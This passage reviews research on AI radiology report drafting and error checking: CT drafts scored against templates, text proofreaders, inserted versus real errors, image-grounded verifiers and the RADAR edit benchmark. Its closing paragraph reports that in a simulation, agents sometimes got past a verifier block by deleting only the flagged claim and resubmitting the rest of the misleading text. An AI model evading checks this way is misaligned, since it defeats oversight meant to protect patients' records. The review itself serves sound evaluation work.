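Most CT models did worse than the template. The researchers tested 13 models on four collections of chest and abdominal scans, which gave 41 results. In 38 of them, the model left significantly more errors than the template, by up to 3.2 per report. Two models beat the template, both on the same chest collection, with 1.67 and 1.91 significant errors per report compared with the template's 2.11. Chest X-ray models did somewhat better, beating the template in 6 of 30 results.

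The template misses every disease but invents none. If a model correctly reports *R* of the significant findings that the template misses and adds *U* unsupported ones, then

model's errors = template's errors − *R* + *U*.

A model therefore beats the template only if *R* is larger than *U*. On one set of abdominal scans, the template left 5.34 significant errors per report. Outside the easiest collection, the best any model did was to get about a quarter of such findings right. At that rate, a model would remove about 1.3 errors per report, so adding two false findings would make it worse than the template.

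Some of the invented findings clearly did not come from the scan. A model called Merlin reported a hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, in 84% of one collection's studies, and in 86% of the studies where the radiologist described a prostate. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of patients whose radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those whose radiologist had not. For NV-Reason-CT, one of the two models that beat the template, the figures were 47% and 11%. Comparing these two rates is a simple test of evidence dependence that requires no image editing, because some patients already have the finding and others do not.

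The comparison treats the radiologist's report as correct, so some "unsupported" findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out. On two of the collections, though, 43 to 69% of the unsupported claims would have to be correct for even the model closest to tying with the template to do so. A stronger objection is that the score gives every significant error the same weight. A draft that finds a tumor and invents two minor abnormalities scores worse than a template that misses the tumor, even though few patients would prefer the template. The result shows that a radiologist would have to delete a lot from these drafts, but not that a template is safer.

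### Proofreading the text

Text checkers look for contradictions inside a report, such as a fracture in the findings and "no fracture" in the conclusion. Their tests on real reports have been the largest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, for *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Two senior radiologists found at least one such error in 4.6% of them. The open model Qwen3 caught 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty. These rates imply that it missed roughly 40 faulty reports and raised roughly 500 false alarms.

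This is an impressive result for proofreading, but the radiologists who set the standard had not seen the scans either. Under the study's definition, a tumor missing from both the findings and the conclusion does not count as an error.

False alarms can far outnumber correct flags. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* describes a test on 1,000 American reports. With a single prompt, only 6.3% of flags were correct. Adding a step that extracted the relevant text and another that re-examined each suspected error raised this to 15.9%. The number of reports needing human review fell from 192 to 88, of which about 14 contained a real error. Many of the early false alarms came from trivial mismatches, such as different dates in the header and text, according to the preprint, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025).

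The researchers blame the rarity of errors, since when nearly all reports are sound, wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. But rarity explains only part of the difference. Qwen3 wrongly flagged about 0.5% of sound reports in Kunming. At that rate, about 73% of its flags would still be correct if only 1.4% of reports had errors. Even with the added steps, the system tested on American reports wrongly flagged about 7.5% of sound ones, so either it was a less precise checker or it was tested on messier reports.

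### Inserted errors and real ones

Real errors are rare and someone has to find them, so researchers often insert errors into good reports. ReXErr is a collection of chest X-ray reports in which individual sentences have been altered and each change labelled. Huang, Yang and colleagues used a test set from it with 8,723 altered sentences and 10,790 unchanged ones. Eight kinds of change affect the facts, such as reporting a present finding as absent. Another three (typing errors, words that sound alike, and repetition) affect only the language. Jev, the model they studied, recognised false negations with an AUROC of 0.977, but it could compare each sentence with the original report.

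An inserted error usually changes only one sentence of the report. If the tester changes "left" to "right" in the findings, the conclusion may still have "left", and a careful reader of the text will notice. But when a radiologist misreads a scan, the findings, conclusion and recommendation all follow from the misreading and agree with one another, so only the scan can expose the mistake. Inserted errors may also share a style of wording that a detector learns to recognise. The PET/CT study, which inserted errors into 11,500 reports, checked for this by testing its detectors on wording that had not appeared in their training.

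In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of 120 errors that Chinese radiologists had made in their daily work and 94% of 148 errors inserted into American reports. The two sets of reports also differed in language and hospital, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much easier inserted errors are to find.

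The mix of errors also differed. Omissions, which the model often missed, made up 27% of the real errors but only 10% of the inserted ones. If the inserted errors had matched the real proportions, DeepSeek-R1 would have found about 88% of them, so more than half of the gap seems to come from which errors the researchers inserted. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) also found that omissions are hard to catch. Its model judges, which had a reference report, detected most of the inserted false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

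Even the real errors in the Chinese study were selected in a way that favored the models. Zhou, Wei and colleagues kept 1,363 of 4,480 reports that radiologists had corrected. They dropped, among others, reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scan again and reports that radiologists had changed because of a misdiagnosis. These exclusions make sense for a test of proofreading, but they remove the errors most likely to harm a patient.

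Inserted errors are not always easy to detect. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists altered 256 reports in four ways each. GPT-4.1, now an old model, flagged 66.5% of the altered reports, and Llama 3.3 flagged 54.0%. GPT-4.1 caught fewer than half of the physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. It did best on unsuitable recommendations, such as an urgent scan for a patient with no abnormal findings. The researchers used a plain prompt and tested only reports with errors, so they could not measure a false alarm rate. Some of the changes may also have been impossible to detect from the text. For example, if a report mentions a brain lesion only once, a model can't tell that its location was changed from the right side to the left.

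### Checking findings against a chest X-ray

*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that takes an X-ray and one finding from a report, predicts whether the finding is real, and draws a box where the finding should be.

The training examples came from real X-rays and reports. Software reduced each sentence to a standard label, such as "edema, present, right lung", and located 36 anatomical regions in the image, which gave each real finding a box. The researchers then made false versions of each finding in three ways:

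- Reversal: "edema" becomes "no edema".
- Relocation: the edema moves to a place where edema appeared in some other patient's X-ray.
- Substitution: a finding that the report doesn't contain, such as a lung cyst, takes the place of the edema.

The largest collection yielded 1.6 million real findings and 27 million false ones. The verifier learned to place the internal representation of an image close to those of its real findings and far from those of the false ones.

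On four test collections, it classified 90 to 94% of findings correctly. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because false findings greatly outnumbered real ones. A program that rejected every finding would have scored between 73 and 92% if the test sets had the same mix as the full collections. The boxes overlapped the correct ones by 49 to 57% on average, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This was better than two earlier systems, but with this much overlap a box often marks only the correct part of the lung, not the exact location of the finding.

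Mahmood and colleagues used the verifier to estimate the error level of seven report generators and compared the estimates with scores based on the true findings. The paper's main result is a concordance of 0.997, where 1 means that the two sets of scores are identical. But each score is an average over all the images in a collection, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The verifier could be very good at telling which generator makes more errors and still be wrong about many individual findings, and a doctor with one patient's report needs the results for individual findings to be accurate.

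It is also unclear how much the verifier relies on the image. Random substitution will often pick rare findings, so a model could learn that "lung cyst" is usually false without looking at the X-ray. Repeating the test with X-rays swapped between patients would show how accurate the verifier is without the correct image. The verifier cannot find omissions, because it checks only what the report contains. Mahmood and colleagues leave omissions to future work. The false findings they created also included no errors of severity.

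### Checking a proposed edit against a CT scan

In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes a preliminary report at night and a senior radiologist corrects it later. These corrections show real errors. In *RADAR*, Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026) collected 50 abdominal CT scans from an emergency department in Seattle, each with both versions of the report. GPT-4o listed the differences, and a radiologist corrected the list and turned each difference into a proposed edit. This gave 255 edits, such as adding a finding the trainee had missed.

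A model receives the scan, the preliminary report and one proposed edit. It has to decide whether the scan supports the edit, how serious the problem is, and whether the edit is a correction, an addition or a clarification. The model does not see the senior radiologist's report, so the task resembles a real review.

The annotating radiologist fully agreed with 220 of the 255 real corrections and rejected only eight, so a model could do well by approving everything. Sun and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 write 203 plausible but false edits, which a radiologist checked. The table shows how three models, all since replaced by newer versions, judged the edits in the test portion. For each model, it uses the setting that was most accurate on the full test set. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

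| Model and input | Correct on 153 real edits | Correct on 121 false edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, video of all slices | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 20 slices | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-plus, video of all slices | 50% | 79% |
| Approving every edit | 86% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro approved nearly all the edits, including most of the false ones. Gemini 3 Pro was much better at telling real edits from false ones, but it misjudged a third of the real ones. If a hospital used it to screen corrections, it would wrongly flag many sound ones. Showing the models more of the scan did not reliably help. Every model had more trouble judging severity than identifying the type of edit, which is mostly clear from the wording. Accuracy on severity never exceeded 56% on the full test set.

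The false edits raise the same problem as inserted errors. GPT-5.2 made them by altering valid statements, so some may contradict the preliminary report or sound less likely, and Gemini 3 Pro could have rejected those from the text alone. Sun and colleagues tested different numbers of slices but report no run without the scan, which would have shown whether this happened. *RADAR* also leaves out edits that refer to earlier scans, although doctors often want to know what has changed since the last scan.

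### Drafts and verifiers in hospitals

*FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that companies need FDA authorisation to sell software in the United States that turns an image directly into a draft report, and that none had it in June 2026. Some radiology practices were using such tools in research studies with ethics approval. The FDA had given two of the tools, from Cognita and Aidoc, a breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with the agency but is not an approval. A third company, Harrison.ai, received the designation in November, and its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), still describes the product as investigational.

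Presto, on sale since June, instead builds a draft by taking findings from separate AI models that the practice has chosen and inserting them into the radiologist's own template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

The best evidence from live care comes from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where radiologists used AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) found a 15.5% gain in documentation efficiency, with no change in accuracy as rated by other radiologists (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*). In another prospective study, drafts slightly improved junior radiologists' reports, raising the average quality score from 4.12 to 4.36 (*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*). A senior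 radiologist reviewed every report before it went out. Both studies tested radiologists working with drafts, so their results don't conflict with the poor scores of unedited CT drafts.

Text checkers are good at finding the misheard words and left-right mix-ups in dictated reports. They have fewer signs of error to detect in a model's draft, which usually reads smoothly even when it describes a collapsed lung that isn't in the image. The radiologist therefore remains the main check against the image.

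Text checkers have also moved into clinical use. *RadCLARE* describes one trained on 1.4 million Chinese reports. In a sample of 1,000 reports, it caught 437 of 506 errors and raised about 58 false alarms. The sample had about one error for every two reports, a much higher rate than in the Kunming sample. Where errors are rarer, a larger share of the checker's flags would be false.

The closest test of a verifier that can stop an AI system before it writes to a record was a simulation. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six models complete documentation tasks with invented patients, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. Many of the files contained a misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side. Without a verifier, 19.4% of attempts led to a serious error. Fixed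 rules lowered this to 16.7%, and adding a language model as a checker lowered it to 13.2%.

With both safeguards in place, 404 of the 595 blocked actions would have been harmless. Replacing the checker with a larger model did not reduce errors further in the two systems where the researchers tried it. A serious error still got through in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one correct block, in some cases because the model deleted only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading text.
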